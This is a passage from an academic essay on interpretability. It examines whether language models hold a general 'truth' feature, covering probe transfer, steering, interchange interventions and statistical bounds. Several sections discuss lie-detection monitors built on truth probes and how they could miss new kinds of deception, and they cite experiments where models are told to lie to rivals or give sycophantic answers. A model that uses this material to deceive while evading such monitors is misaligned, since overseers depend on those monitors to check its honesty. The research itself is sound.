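Ying and colleagues wanted to predict which probes would transfer. The usual measure of how alike two directions are is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. But activations vary far more along some directions than others. In their data, most of the variation lay along fewer than 200 dimensions out of 8,192. Two probes may differ greatly along the remaining dimensions without this affecting their scores. A better measure gives more weight to the dimensions that vary:

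similarity = w₁ᵀΣw₂ / √(w₁ᵀΣw₁ × w₂ᵀΣw₂)

Here w₁ and w₂ are the two probes' weights, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each dimension varies and which dimensions vary together. Suppose the activations have two dimensions that vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. Let w₁ = (1, 3) and w₂ = (1, −3). The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the directions seem almost opposite. The weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, because both probes have the same weight on the first dimension, which varies far more than the second.

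The weighted measure predicted transfer almost perfectly, accounting for 98% of the variance in AUROC (R² = 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the formula is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test statements. A probe trained on the test domain is almost always right there, so any probe whose scores correlate closely with it must do well too. The result explains transfer in terms of agreement between probes, but it doesn't identify the property they agree about. The measure also can't predict transfer to a subject for which we have no labels, because we need labels to train the second probe.

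In Ying and colleagues' data, many pairs of probes transferred well even though the ordinary cosine between them was near zero. This weakens one kind of evidence for separate truth features. Poulis and colleagues found that adding an instruction rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, but they measured the rotation with the ordinary cosine. They also found that the probes often failed to transfer, which is better evidence for separate features.

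### Erasing what the domains share

A probe trained on cities may pick up a mixture of features, some that work for every topic and some that work only for cities. To separate them, Ying and colleagues used a two-stage procedure that first finds general directions and then specific ones.

1. Train a probe on all the kinds of statement together. Scale its direction to length 1 and call it v.
2. Remove v from every activation x, using x′ = x − (x·v)v. For example, if v = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1), then x·v = 2 and x′ = (0.8, −0.6), which scores 0 along v.
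3. Train another probe on what remains and repeat. This gives a series of general directions, each at right angles to the others.
4. Once these directions are gone, train a separate probe on each kind of statement. Remove its direction and repeat, to get several specific directions for each kind.

In a fuller version, they also removed directions that only some of the kinds shared before moving on to the last step.

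The first general direction classified between 85 and 100 per cent of cases correctly, depending on the dataset. But each of the next four was also accurate on all the datasets, so no single general direction can be called the model's representation of truth. The specific directions were accurate on their own kind of statement and mostly near chance on the others, partly because the procedure had already removed whatever the kinds had in common. It is more informative that some accurate directions remained after that removal.

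Most of the structure seems to lie between directions shared by all datasets and directions specific to one. In another experiment, Ying and colleagues removed all the linear information about one kind of truth and trained new probes on the rest. These probes remained perfect on their own kinds but transferred to only some of the others. The researchers then modelled each direction as shared by some group of datasets and looked for the simplest arrangement that would produce these results. That arrangement relied most on directions shared by three to six datasets.

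The arrangement also changes during fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, probes trained on ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophantic lies in the 70-billion and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the fine-tuned chat versions, they scored only 0.62 and 0.59. Qwen models showed a similar change, but only when the probes' weights were restricted more heavily.

In this case, fine-tuning made the truth features less general in at least one respect. Ying and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but training that rewards agreement could also have changed the models' answers and their truth features separately. Either way, the finding complicates Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that fine-tuning gives a model's states the function of carrying information about the world.

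### Pushing the model towards the truth

To find out which directions affect behaviour, Ying and colleagues turned to Llama-3.1-8B and 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the gap between them:

gap = log P(right answer) − log P(wrong answer)

They then added a fixed multiple of each direction at layer 15 and measured how much the gap changed. The average change was +0.05 for the specific directions and −0.07 for the general one. Because these are logarithms, the right answer's probability relative to the wrong one's rose by about 5 per cent with the specific directions and fell by about 7 per cent with the general one. The effective specific directions mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but increased the wrong one's probability more.

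The effects were close to zero when the model initially favoured the wrong answer. They grew to about +0.10 and −0.11 on the tenth of questions where the model was most confident of the right answer. Steering therefore strengthened or weakened knowledge the model already had and did little to correct its mistakes.

This is roughly what we would expect if a model used truth features to adjust how much its predictions rely on the facts it has learned. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) trained a one-layer model on sequences that each contain two questions and two answers. In one setting, both answers are right with probability 0.8, and otherwise each is drawn at random from 20 possibilities. The second answer is therefore right with probability of about 0.99 if the first is right, but only 0.05 if the first is wrong, so tracking whether the first is true helps to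 predict the second. The model developed a truth direction and used it to adjust its confidence. But one rule links every question to its answer in this setup, so the result can explain why a model would use a truth feature, but not why it would use the same one for cities, sums and novels.

Ying and colleagues' general direction thus comes closest to the standard of uniformity, though the specific directions come closer to the standard of use. The researchers warn against reading too much into this difference. All the questions were factual, which suits directions trained on facts. The general direction also had to cover sycophantic lies, and the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm. The effects were also small, rarely enough to change an answer. It would help to know how much random directions of the same length shift the gap.

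### A record that the model doesn't consult

Perhaps the general direction does represent truth, but the model doesn't use it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a probe could find something similar in Othello-GPT, a model that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello. The model might store only the list of moves so far, and a powerful enough probe could compute the position of the pieces from that list. The probe would be accurate even though the model didn't use the position to make its predictions.

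The steering results don't really support this picture. A direction that the model ignored would have changed the gap by about zero. The general direction changed it by more than the specific ones did on average, but with the wrong sign. It could still fail the standard of use, which requires a feature to play the role of a belief and not merely to have some influence.

A general direction had a clearer role in another experiment. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to give wrong answers about factual statements. Removing the truth direction that Bürger and colleagues had designed to work both with and without "not" changed the model's "True" or "False" answer on 18.1 per cent of the statements. This direction covers negation and six topics, so it is much less general than one that also covers fiction, ethics and sycophancy.

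Even this is not clear evidence that the model was using truth. When Tiwari and colleagues removed a small set of components that contribute to the direction, 86 of 800 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. This is partly because the model had originally answered "True" 710 times, but about 12 per cent of those answers changed, compared with about 4 per cent of the "False" ones. The components may therefore make the model more likely to answer "True" whether or not the statement is true.

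If a truth feature had no influence, its values would not count as beliefs by Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. We could say that the information was present in the model, but not that the model believed Paris was in France. A monitor could still use the feature, because detecting a falsehood only requires a reliable correlation. But the correlation might not last. Training adjusts a model according to its output, so it would not directly preserve a feature that doesn't affect the output.

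### A sum that the probe makes

Ying and colleagues suggest instead that a general direction may be a combination of specific ones that only the probe adds together. Suppose a model has one feature for statements about cities and another for statements about sums. The first is 1 for a true statement about a city, −1 for a false one and 0 for any statement about a sum. The second takes the same values for true and false statements about sums and is 0 for any statement about a city. A probe with the weights (1, 1) adds the two features and classifies every statement correctly. The probe's direction looks like a general truth direction, but no part of the model has to add the two features.

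A probe with the weights (1, −1) would detect the odd property "true if about a city, false if about a sum" just as accurately. So when a joint probe succeeds, the generality may come from the labels we chose. This could also explain how Ying and colleagues' joint probe handled the expectation-inverted statements. The model may have a truth feature that responds mainly after the prompt about a dishonest person, and the probe may have given it a negative weight.

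Combining features in this way has limits. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) tested language models in a game where they were supposed to report a secret digit, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. No weighted sum of the answer the game calls for and the listener's role can give the digit in every case, because the answer would need a positive weight for an ally and a negative one for a rival. Yet a probe trained on both roles recovered the digit perfectly in every main configuration, so the activations must have contained more than those two features. They may have also contained a copy of the digit, since the prompt stated it.

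The explanation also doesn't fully fit the steering results. In the example with cities and sums, pushing the activation along (1, 1) raises the cities feature just as much as pushing it equally far along (1, −1), so either should help with a question about a city. A combination of helpful features should also help, so the general direction must have included something harmful. The part that covers sycophancy is the obvious candidate.

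The general direction also cannot be a sum of the specific directions that Ying and colleagues extracted, because their erasure procedure places those at right angles to it. In the example, removing (1, 1) would leave only (1, −1), which is neither the cities feature nor the sums feature. If the probe combines features that the model uses, the procedure may not have found them.

Tiwari and colleagues tried to find such components more directly. They used a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a list of 16,384. They ranked the directions by how closely each matched the truth probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only 22 directions were in the top 200 of both rankings. Removing 16 that ranked highly on both changed 12.1 per cent of the answers, while removing the 16 closest to the probe changed only 6.8 per cent.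 Much of what changed the probe's score had little influence on the model.

However, removing the 16 components that contributed most to the probe's scores changed 17.6 per cent of the answers. A component's contribution depends on how strongly it is active as well as on its weight in the probe. So the truth probe contained useful information about what drives the model's behaviour, but its weights alone were a poor guide to it.

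If the general direction is the probe's own combination of features, scores along it can be evidence about what the model represents, but they are not the model's beliefs. A monitor built on it should work for the kinds of falsehood used in its training, but we would have no particular reason to trust it on a new kind, since the feature for that kind might not be in the combination. Ying and colleagues therefore recommend training detectors on data as varied as possible, and warn that new kinds of deception may still go undetected.

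### Many truth features

We could instead say that the specific directions represent truth, each for its own kind of statement. This view takes into account which directions the model uses, and it resembles defining truth in arithmetic one level at a time, with a formula for each level. But those formulas are all built the same way, which gave us a reason to see each one as part of a definition of truth. If the model's specific directions have nothing in common, the one for cities could just as well represent whether a city and a country belong together.

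Some evidence suggests that different language models arrange their truth directions in a similar way. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) compared separate truth directions for different categories of fact in 14 small language models, and found that much the same categories had similar directions in each model. The agreement was positive for all 91 pairs of models and averaged 0.798 after a correction for measurement error. The pattern was absent before the first layer, so the models must have computed it. But it could reflect how the topics themselves are related, for example if truths about rivers and truths about mountains have similar directions because rivers and mountains are similar topics.

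Steering can also be misleading about which directions represent truth. Jayabahu compared two probes on Gemma-2-9B when a prompt told it to deceive rivals. One probe was trained only on conversations with allies, where the true digit and the answer the game calls for are always the same. The other was also trained on conversations with rivals, where the two differ. When the true digit was 1, steering with the ally-only direction moved the share of truthful answers to rivals between 16 and 93 per cent, while steering with the direction trained on both roles moved it only between 37 and 52 per cent. The more effective direction may have been closer to the answer the model was about to give. Something similar could explain part of the effect of Ying and colleagues' specific directions, so successful steering doesn't show that a direction is about truth.

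If a model has only separate representations of truth for different subjects, we can ascribe beliefs to it one subject at a time. We might say that it believes that Paris is in France and that 5 × 7 = 35, but deny that it has any single state of taking something to be true. A monitor would need a probe for each subject and a way to detect statements that belong to none of them.

The separate features may also form a single representation together, but only if the rest of the model treats them as interchangeable in the ways that matter for truth. We could test this with a statement that joins a claim about geography to one about a definition, such as "Paris is in France and a triangle has four sides." Pushing the definition feature from "false" to "true" should make the model accept the whole statement, and then pushing the geography feature from "true" to "false" should make it reject the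 statement again. These results would show that the model itself combines the two features as truth requires, which a probe that adds them up cannot show.

Herrmann and Levinstein say that a model which tracked truth piecemeal would have beliefs in *some* sense but would lack a single belief-like representation. Uniformity depends on our methods, though, so the pieces could count as a uniform representation if we knew a rule for finding the right feature for each statement. Requiring such a rule seems reasonable. If later layers can select the feature that applies to a statement, there should be a rule for us to find. Without it, we couldn't use the features to monitor statements whose truth we don't know.

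On this view, a monitor would read whichever feature applies to the statement. It would be harder to build than a single probe, but it would follow the states that the model's answers depend on. It could also fail by choosing the wrong feature or by encountering a kind of statement for which the model has no feature.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) discusses *interpretationism*, the view that a system has a belief if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has that belief. On this view, belief needs no particular internal feature, so a model could believe that Paris is in France whether its behaviour depends on one truth feature or fifty. The paper also reports that the probabilities models state in words are fairly good measures of their beliefs, especially in highly capable models. These statements may be all we need to ascribe beliefs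 to a cooperative model. They are less helpful for catching a model that misreports what it believes, which is the main reason for wanting a truth feature.

The conflict between generality and use may also be less serious than these experiments suggest. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, applied Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards to a range of models. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering along probe directions reliably changed their behaviour. Probes trained on varied data gave directions that were consistent across subjects, although coherence was only moderate. The results were most encouraging for single attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information from one token to another. Ying and colleagues looked for truth directions in the whole residual stream, so they could have missed a feature in one head that is both fairly general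 and used by the model.

For now, a combination of partly shared features seems the best explanation of Ying and colleagues' results. This explains why probes transfer between some kinds of truth and not others, and why a joint probe can succeed where narrower ones fail. The steering results are too small, and cover too few kinds of question, to show that the model does not properly use a general truth feature. But they give us a reason not to conclude that a model has a general belief state just because one probe can correctly classify everything we trained it on.

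## How can the extent of a partial representation be stated and measured?

We can easily tell where Yetman's highway map is accurate by checking it against the city. With a feature in a neural network, we have to work out what it stands for and where we can trust it at the same time. We can't determine either from a probe's score, so researchers have developed tests that alter a feature and check how the model's output changes. Some recent versions of these tests also identify the inputs on which an interpretation holds.

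### Swapping a state between two inputs

These tests compare a network with a simple algorithm that might explain how it does a task. For adding two-digit numbers, a natural candidate is the method children learn at school: add the ones digits, carry a 1 if they total 10 or more, then add the tens digits and the carry. If a network works this way, some part of it should hold the carry. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, shows how to check this with the sums 17 + 25 and 30 + 47.

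1. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25. The ones digits come to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42.
2. Run the algorithm on 30 + 47. The ones digits come to 7, so the carry is 0.
3. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25 again, but replace its carry with the 0 from the other sum. The answer is now 32.
4. Make the same change in the network. Record the state that supposedly holds the carry while the network processes 30 + 47, copy it into the network while it processes 17 + 25, and let the later layers finish.
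5. Compare the two answers. If the network also says 32, the swap supports the interpretation.

Researchers call this an *interchange intervention*. The input that the network completes is the *base* (17 + 25), and the input that supplies the copied state is the *source* (30 + 47). If the network and the algorithm agree under every relevant intervention, the algorithm is a *causal abstraction* of the network. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* gives the general condition:

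τ(Run(N after i)) = Run(A after ω(i))

Here N is the network, A is the algorithm and i is a change to the network. The map τ translates the network's states into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. We should get the same result whether we change the network and translate the outcome, or translate the change and run the algorithm with that change applied.

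Real networks rarely meet this condition exactly, so researchers report the share of swaps that succeed, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, define it over a set D of base–source pairs. In simplified notation:

IIA = (1/|D|) × Σ 1[N(b, s) = A(b, s)]

N(b, s) is the network's output on base b with the state from source s swapped in, and A(b, s) is the algorithm's output after the matching swap. The bracket is 1 if the two outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and |D| is the number of pairs. If the outputs are equal for 780 of 1,000 pairs, the IIA is 0.78.

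Steering can push a feature to a value it never has in practice, but a swap only uses values that the network produces for real inputs. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that swaps therefore support a weaker claim, limited to states the network itself produces. That restriction is reasonable here because we want to know what a feature does in normal operation.

The state that holds a variable is usually spread over many neurons. *Distributed alignment search* (DAS) searches for it by rotating the axes of the activation space, swapping values along the new axes, and adjusting the rotation until as many swaps as possible succeed. When Mueller and colleagues used DAS to look for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) was 65 per cent at the best layer.

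### What an average can hide

An IIA of 65 per cent is ambiguous because different patterns of failure can produce it. Suppose an interpretation works for every swap between inputs in a certain group and fails whenever the base or the source lies outside the group. If the group contains a share q of all inputs, the IIA is q², so an IIA of 0.65 would mean that the interpretation holds without exception on about 81 per cent of inputs. But we would get the same figure if every swap had a 65 per cent chance of working, with no pattern to the failures, and then we couldn't say where the interpretation holds.

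Pîslar and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers and about 120 million parameters, to add three numbers from 1 to 10. They could find each number separately in the early layers, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, algorithms that add two of the numbers first were accurate for some swaps and not others. This suggested that a single layer might have reached different stages of the calculation for different inputs.

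They therefore combined several algorithms and assigned each input to one of them. A combined algorithm might, for example, describe a layer as having already added the first two numbers for some inputs but still holding them separately for others. Inputs that fit none of the candidates go to a *trivial* algorithm, which produces the answer in a single step. The trivial algorithm is always accurate because it specifies no intermediate steps.

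An interpretation that assigns every input to the trivial algorithm is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. Pîslar and colleagues call the share of inputs assigned to the other algorithms the *strength* of an interpretation. They set a minimum IIA and look for the strongest interpretation that reaches it. For each algorithm, their procedure starts with the inputs whose swaps succeed most often and adds more until the IIA would fall below the minimum. It keeps the algorithm that covers the most inputs, then repeats on the remaining inputs.

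The method also worked well on a second task, in which GPT-2 small judged logical formulas such as "not ((not X) and Y)", with only 64 possible inputs. When every swap had to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than about half of the inputs, but one combination of algorithms covered 75 per cent and another 88 per cent. In one combination that covered 75 per cent, layer 10 holds X itself for some inputs and the result of applying the inner operation to X for others. When only 80 per cent of swaps had to succeed, single algorithms could cover every input. A claim about how far a representation extends therefore has to include the error rate it allows.

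A more finely divided interpretation can always fit at least as well, which brings back the problem of error. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* describes a hypothetical network that judges whether two things are the same and almost perfectly matches a simple algorithm for that task. One pair of different things puts the network into the state that normally goes with sameness, and it gives the wrong answer. The network seems to have misrepresented the pair, but a second algorithm with an exception for this pair would match the network perfectly, and on that interpretation there is no mistake.

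The paper concludes that misrepresentation seems to depend on our sometimes preferring a less accurate abstraction. It suggests we might do so because simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do, and because the larger system may treat the odd response as an error and tend to correct it. Pîslar and colleagues' measure of strength can't justify this preference, because an interpretation with many special cases can be just as strong as one with none.

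### Sorting the inputs

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) use the swaps to find the domain of a single interpretation. They first discard every input that the network gets wrong, so they don't mistake a failure at the task for a failure of the interpretation. This also removes the inputs on which a misrepresentation led to a wrong answer, so we can't learn much about those from this method.

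They then draw a graph with a point for each remaining input and connect two points if swaps between them succeed in both directions. If every point in a group is connected to every other, the group is a *clique*, and the interpretation holds for every pair in it. A few stray failures could break up a large clique, so they look for *quasi-cliques*, which need only 98 per cent of the possible connections. The search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding whichever input leaves the group most densely connected. The largest group it finds becomes a *bucket*. Finally, they train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

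In one experiment, researchers gave Google's Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asked a question such as "Who filled a cup?" They tested the interpretation that the model tracks the position of the relevant sentence and uses it to find the name. Only 24 per cent of pairs of inputs were connected in the resulting graph. The main group of inputs mostly contained questions about the first three sentences and the last one, and the remaining inputs were mostly about the six in the middle. Other researchers had already found this pattern by plotting results by position, but here it came directly from the graph.

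The classifier that used only the position of the sentence selected inputs with an IIA of 90 per cent, while the one that used features from inside the model reached 98 per cent. Position is therefore a good description of where the interpretation holds, but the model's internal features identify those inputs more precisely.

### Part of the answer, or all of something else?

Li and colleagues' simplest experiment shows why a good bucket doesn't settle what a feature represents. They trained GPT-2 small on a logical task with three conditions, o1, o2 and o3, each of which is true half the time. The correct output is

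o5 = (o1 and o2) or o3

Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction at layer 7 that seemed to represent o5, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of about 0.78. The graph divided the inputs by whether "o1 and o2" is true.

Suppose the direction carries only o3, and the model computes "o1 and o2" elsewhere and combines the two later. The values of o3 and o5 differ only when o1 and o2 are both true and o3 is false, which happens one time in eight. A feature that tracks only o3 therefore agrees with o5 on 87.5 per cent of inputs, and someone using a probe could easily mistake it for an imperfect representation of o5.

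We can also work out the IIA this feature would have if we interpreted it as o5. After a swap, the network combines "o1 and o2" from the base with o3 from the source. The interpretation predicts that the network will output the source's o5.

| "o1 and o2" in the base | "o1 and o2" in the source | Share of swaps | Network's output | Predicted output | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 9/16 | source's o3 | source's o3 | 1 |
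| true | true | 1/16 | true | true | 1 |
| true | false | 3/16 | true | source's o3 | 1/2 |
| false | true | 3/16 | source's o3 | true | 1/2 |

Swaps within a bucket always succeed, and swaps between buckets succeed half the time. The expected IIA is therefore 10/16 × 1 + 6/16 × 1/2 = 0.8125, near the 0.78 that Li and colleagues measured. The graph separates the buckets more sharply than one would expect from these figures, because it connects two inputs only if swaps succeed in both directions. For inputs in different buckets, this happens only when o3 is true in both, which is a quarter of the time.

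We can now describe the feature as representing either o5 on part of the domain or o3 everywhere. We can't tell which description is better from swaps within a bucket, because o5 and o3 are the same when "o1 and o2" is false, and when it is true, the output is true whatever we copy. But if "o1 and o2" is true in the base, and both it and o3 are false in the source, the output should become false if the feature represents o5 and stay true if it represents o3. A feature that carried only o3 would pass every test of the o3 description, including the swaps between buckets, and Li and colleagues found o3 at the same place in the network.

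They used the buckets to look for a better interpretation. After finding that "o1 and o2" separates the inputs, they added it to the algorithm as a separate variable, looked for it in the network, and sorted the inputs again. This second round picked out o1, so they had recovered the whole calculation starting from the output alone.

Truth and close association coincide on plain city statements, just as o5 and o3 do when "o1 and o2" is false. On negated statements, combining association with "not" also gives the right answer. We therefore have to swap between plain and negated statements to find out which property the feature represents, because swaps within either group can't distinguish truth from association.

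A feature can also pass within a bucket automatically. In the bucket where "o1 and o2" is true, o5 is always true, so swapping it should never change the output, and even a feature with no connection to o5 would pass.

This matters for another of Li and colleagues' experiments, which looked for the language of a city in Llama-3.1-8B using prompts such as "People in Paris speak". The overall IIA was only 14.3 per cent, but it was about 98 per cent within a bucket of English-speaking cities and within a bucket of Spanish-speaking ones. Li and colleagues take this to show that the feature distinguishes a few major languages. However, copying a state from one English-speaking city to another should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that had no effect would also count as a success. Swaps between cities with different languages would have to succeed to show that the feature carries information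 about language, and most of them failed.

### Domains chosen after the fact

If a representation only has to work on some domain, any feature may seem to represent anything. Suppose we toss a coin for each of 400 statements and let heads mean "true". The coin will be right for roughly 200 of them, and if we choose those as the domain, it will be right every time.

However we describe the 200 statements, the coin will be right on only about half of the new statements that fit the description. We should therefore accept a domain only if we can describe it without mentioning the feature's successes, and if the feature also succeeds on inputs that fit the description but weren't used to choose the domain. The domain also can't be trivially small. Li and colleagues' search allows a bucket of only two inputs, which would hardly support a claim about representation.

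There is no exact size at which a domain stops being trivial. A map that shows only a city's highways can be useful, even if they are a very small part of the city. For a truth feature, the domain of all plain statements about where cities are seems large enough to be interesting, but a domain of ten statements about Paris does not.

The property also has to vary within the domain. In the toy task, the inputs where o3 is true form a clique that contains half of all inputs. Because o5 is always true in this clique, we can't use it to determine whether the feature represents o5, even though the clique is easy to describe and would predict new cases perfectly.

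The early-layer city feature meets all these conditions for statements of the form "The city of X is in Y". We can recognize such statements by their grammar, the probe worked on new ones, and both true and false ones are plentiful. A random feature would almost certainly fail the conditions. They don't rule out close association, though, because close association also meets them on the same domain.

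A similar problem arises because we can choose how to translate a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove under reasonable assumptions that if we allow arbitrarily complicated translations, we can map any network to any algorithm. Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear translations, but these can also go wrong.

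### Swaps that create their own effect

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes how a swap can succeed even though the model doesn't work as the interpretation claims. Its first example is the interpretation that a language model uses "is" after "The man next to the counter" and "are" after "The woman next to the counter". No competent model follows this rule, but a model may have one direction that varies with the subject's gender and another that affects whether the verb is singular or plural.

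Suppose that gender is 3 for a woman and −3 for a man, and that a positive value on the number direction makes the verb plural. Both sentences have a singular subject, with a number value of −1, so their states are (3, −1) for the woman and (−3, −1) for the man. If we replace the component along the diagonal (1, 1) in the man's sentence with the one from the woman's, we add (3, 3) to his state and get (0, 2). The number value is now positive, so the model writes "are", even though the two sentences differed only in gender.

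Sutter and colleagues found that this can happen with an interpretation that researchers take seriously. When they looked again for the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, using translations slightly more flexible than rotations, many more swaps succeeded. At layer 20, one of the directions involved separated sums with a carry from sums without one. A second direction, at right angles to the first, raised or lowered the answer by ten. When they removed both directions, the model still got 98.8 per cent of sums right, compared with 99.1 per cent before. Removing random directions also made almost no difference.

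This is strong evidence that the model doesn't need the directions to add, though it may still use them, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. A high IIA is therefore not enough to show that a feature plays the role we assign to it. We should also remove the feature and check whether the model gets worse at the task.

### Baselines and error bounds

A score is only informative in comparison with what a much simpler explanation would produce. For probes, *How High Is 0.6?* proposes a *floor*, the score that a classifier can reach using a simple description of the input, such as the words and letters of a statement. It then measures how much of the remaining room the probe covers:

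share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For truth probes, the ceiling is 1. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of two numbers. The floor on these statements is at least 0.97, because the larger number can be identified from the wording, so even a perfect probe would exceed the floor by at most 0.03. When they tested these probes on the meanings of Spanish words, the floor was 0.49 and the probes' accuracy was 0.97. The probes recovered (0.97 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49), or 94 per cent, of the gap between the floor and the ceiling.

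The floor can also help us interpret a failure. A classifier that learns from the wording of "larger than" statements gets every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probe for Llama-2-13B scored almost as low, at 0.07, so it may have relied on similar cues. The probe for Llama-2-70B scored 0.55, which is close to chance and fits that explanation much less well. *How High Is 0.6?* recommends stating the baseline before looking at the scores, since otherwise we could choose one that makes a probe look good.

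For interchange interventions, the natural baseline is the IIA of a swap that has no effect. In the toy task, this is about 0.53 for o5, because o5 is true with probability 5/8 and two random inputs therefore have the same o5 with probability (5/8)² + (3/8)². The o3 feature's expected IIA of 0.8125 covers 60 per cent of the range between that baseline and a perfect score, which is less than the raw 81 per cent might suggest.

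We also need to know how far chance could have moved the score. If researchers decide in advance to test n random swaps, then with probability 1 − δ the measured IIA lies within

√(ln(2/δ) / (2n))

of the true value. For 5,000 swaps and 95 per cent confidence, this is about 0.019. But researchers often check the results as they come in and stop when they seem clear, which makes this bound invalid. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives bounds that hold however often we look. The simplest of them is 0.046 for 5,000 swaps, and a more complicated method often gives much tighter ones.

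Choosing the best of several candidates also makes a result look better than it is. Asiaee suggests dividing δ by the number of candidates. If we try 20 possible domains and report the best, each needs a δ of 0.0025 instead of 0.05. With the same number of swaps, this widens the bound from 0.019 to 0.026. These calculations assume that each swap uses a fresh pair of inputs. Li and colleagues made over 260,000 swaps by testing all pairs of 512 prompts, but these swaps aren't independent because they reuse the same prompts.

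The result also depends on which swaps we make. Asiaee replaced a layer of 512 units in a network that recognizes handwritten digits with a simpler version that had 256. The two networks agreed 98 per cent of the time when each unit had a 10 per cent chance of being part of a swap, but only 56 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. We therefore have to specify the range of interventions as well as the range of inputs. Asiaee stresses that the bounds apply to the IIA value and not to its interpretation. A parasite feature could have a high IIA that is known very precisely.

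### True about a subject matter

Once we know the domain, we still have to decide how to judge the claim "This feature represents truth". Calling it simply false seems too harsh when the feature works perfectly on plain city statements. The philosophers David Lewis and Stephen Yablo developed an idea that lets us be more exact.

Lewis proposed in 1988 that a subject matter is a way of grouping possible worlds. The weather in Paris, for example, groups together worlds where the weather there is exactly the same. Yablo's book *Aboutness* (2014) uses this idea to explain how a false statement can be true about something. Suppose it is raining in Paris but not in Rome. The statement "It is raining in Paris and Rome" is false, but it is true in a possible world that has exactly the same weather in Paris and where it is also raining in Rome. So the statement is true *about* the weather in Paris.

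We can treat the feature's scores on plain city statements as a subject matter. "This feature represents truth" is true about those scores, because a feature that represented truth in general could have exactly the same ones. It isn't true about the scores on negated statements, because no feature that represented truth in general would get nearly all of them the wrong way round.

This test is easy to pass. "It is raining in Rome" counts as true about the weather in Paris just because it doesn't concern Paris. Yablo therefore uses a stricter notion, that a statement is partly true if it has a true *part*, which must follow from the statement without adding a new subject matter. "It is raining in Paris" is a part of "It is raining in Paris and Rome". "It is raining in Rome or snow is white" follows from "It is raining in Rome", but it isn't a part because it adds the colour of snow, so its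 truth doesn't make the original statement partly true.

Suppose "This feature represents truth" means that, for every kind of statement, the feature scores true ones above false ones. This claim has a part for each kind of statement. The part about plain city statements is true and the part about negated ones is false, so the whole claim is partly true. If we state the domain, people know which part they can rely on.

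But the claim that a feature represents truth is also a claim about what the feature is about, and we can't divide that into separate claims about each kind of statement. In the toy task, "This feature represents o5" is partly true in the same sense, because the feature's values match o5 whenever "o1 and o2" is false. Yet the feature may carry only o3. So a claim about a feature's performance can be partly true even if the feature is about something else.

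### A template for claims about features

A claim about a partial representation should therefore include more than a property and a score. The table lists seven things to include and gives each one for Poulis and colleagues' city feature at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| What to state | Early-layer city feature |
|---|---|
| **Vehicle** | The probe's direction at layer 7, a list of 4,096 weights applied at the full stop |
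| **Property** | Truth |
| **Domain** | Statements of the form "The city of X is in Y", without "not" |
| **Accuracy over baseline** | AUROC close to 1 on 478 new statements. In *How High Is 0.6?*, a classifier that saw only the wording of city statements had an accuracy of 0.46, where chance is 0.50 |
| **Pattern of failure** | Reversal on negated statements, with an AUROC close to 0 |
| **Causal role** | Unknown, because Poulis and colleagues did not study the model's outputs |
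| **Rivals excluded** | The wording alone, and whether the sentence contains "not". Close association, likelihood and the truth value that the sentence would have without "not" remain possible |

Swapping the feature's value between statements would help to identify its causal role. Suppose the model has to label each statement "TRUE" or "FALSE". While it processes "The city of Paris is in France", we could copy in the feature's value from "The city of Paris is in Australia". If the label changes to "FALSE", the later layers probably use the feature, although they could be using it as a measure of either truth or association.

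We could then copy the low value from "The city of Paris is not in Australia" into "The city of Paris is not in France". If the later layers use the feature as a measure of association and combine it with "not", the label should change from "FALSE" to "TRUE". If they use a low value as a sign of falsehood, "FALSE" should become more probable, and that result would give us a reason to call low scores on true negated statements errors about truth.
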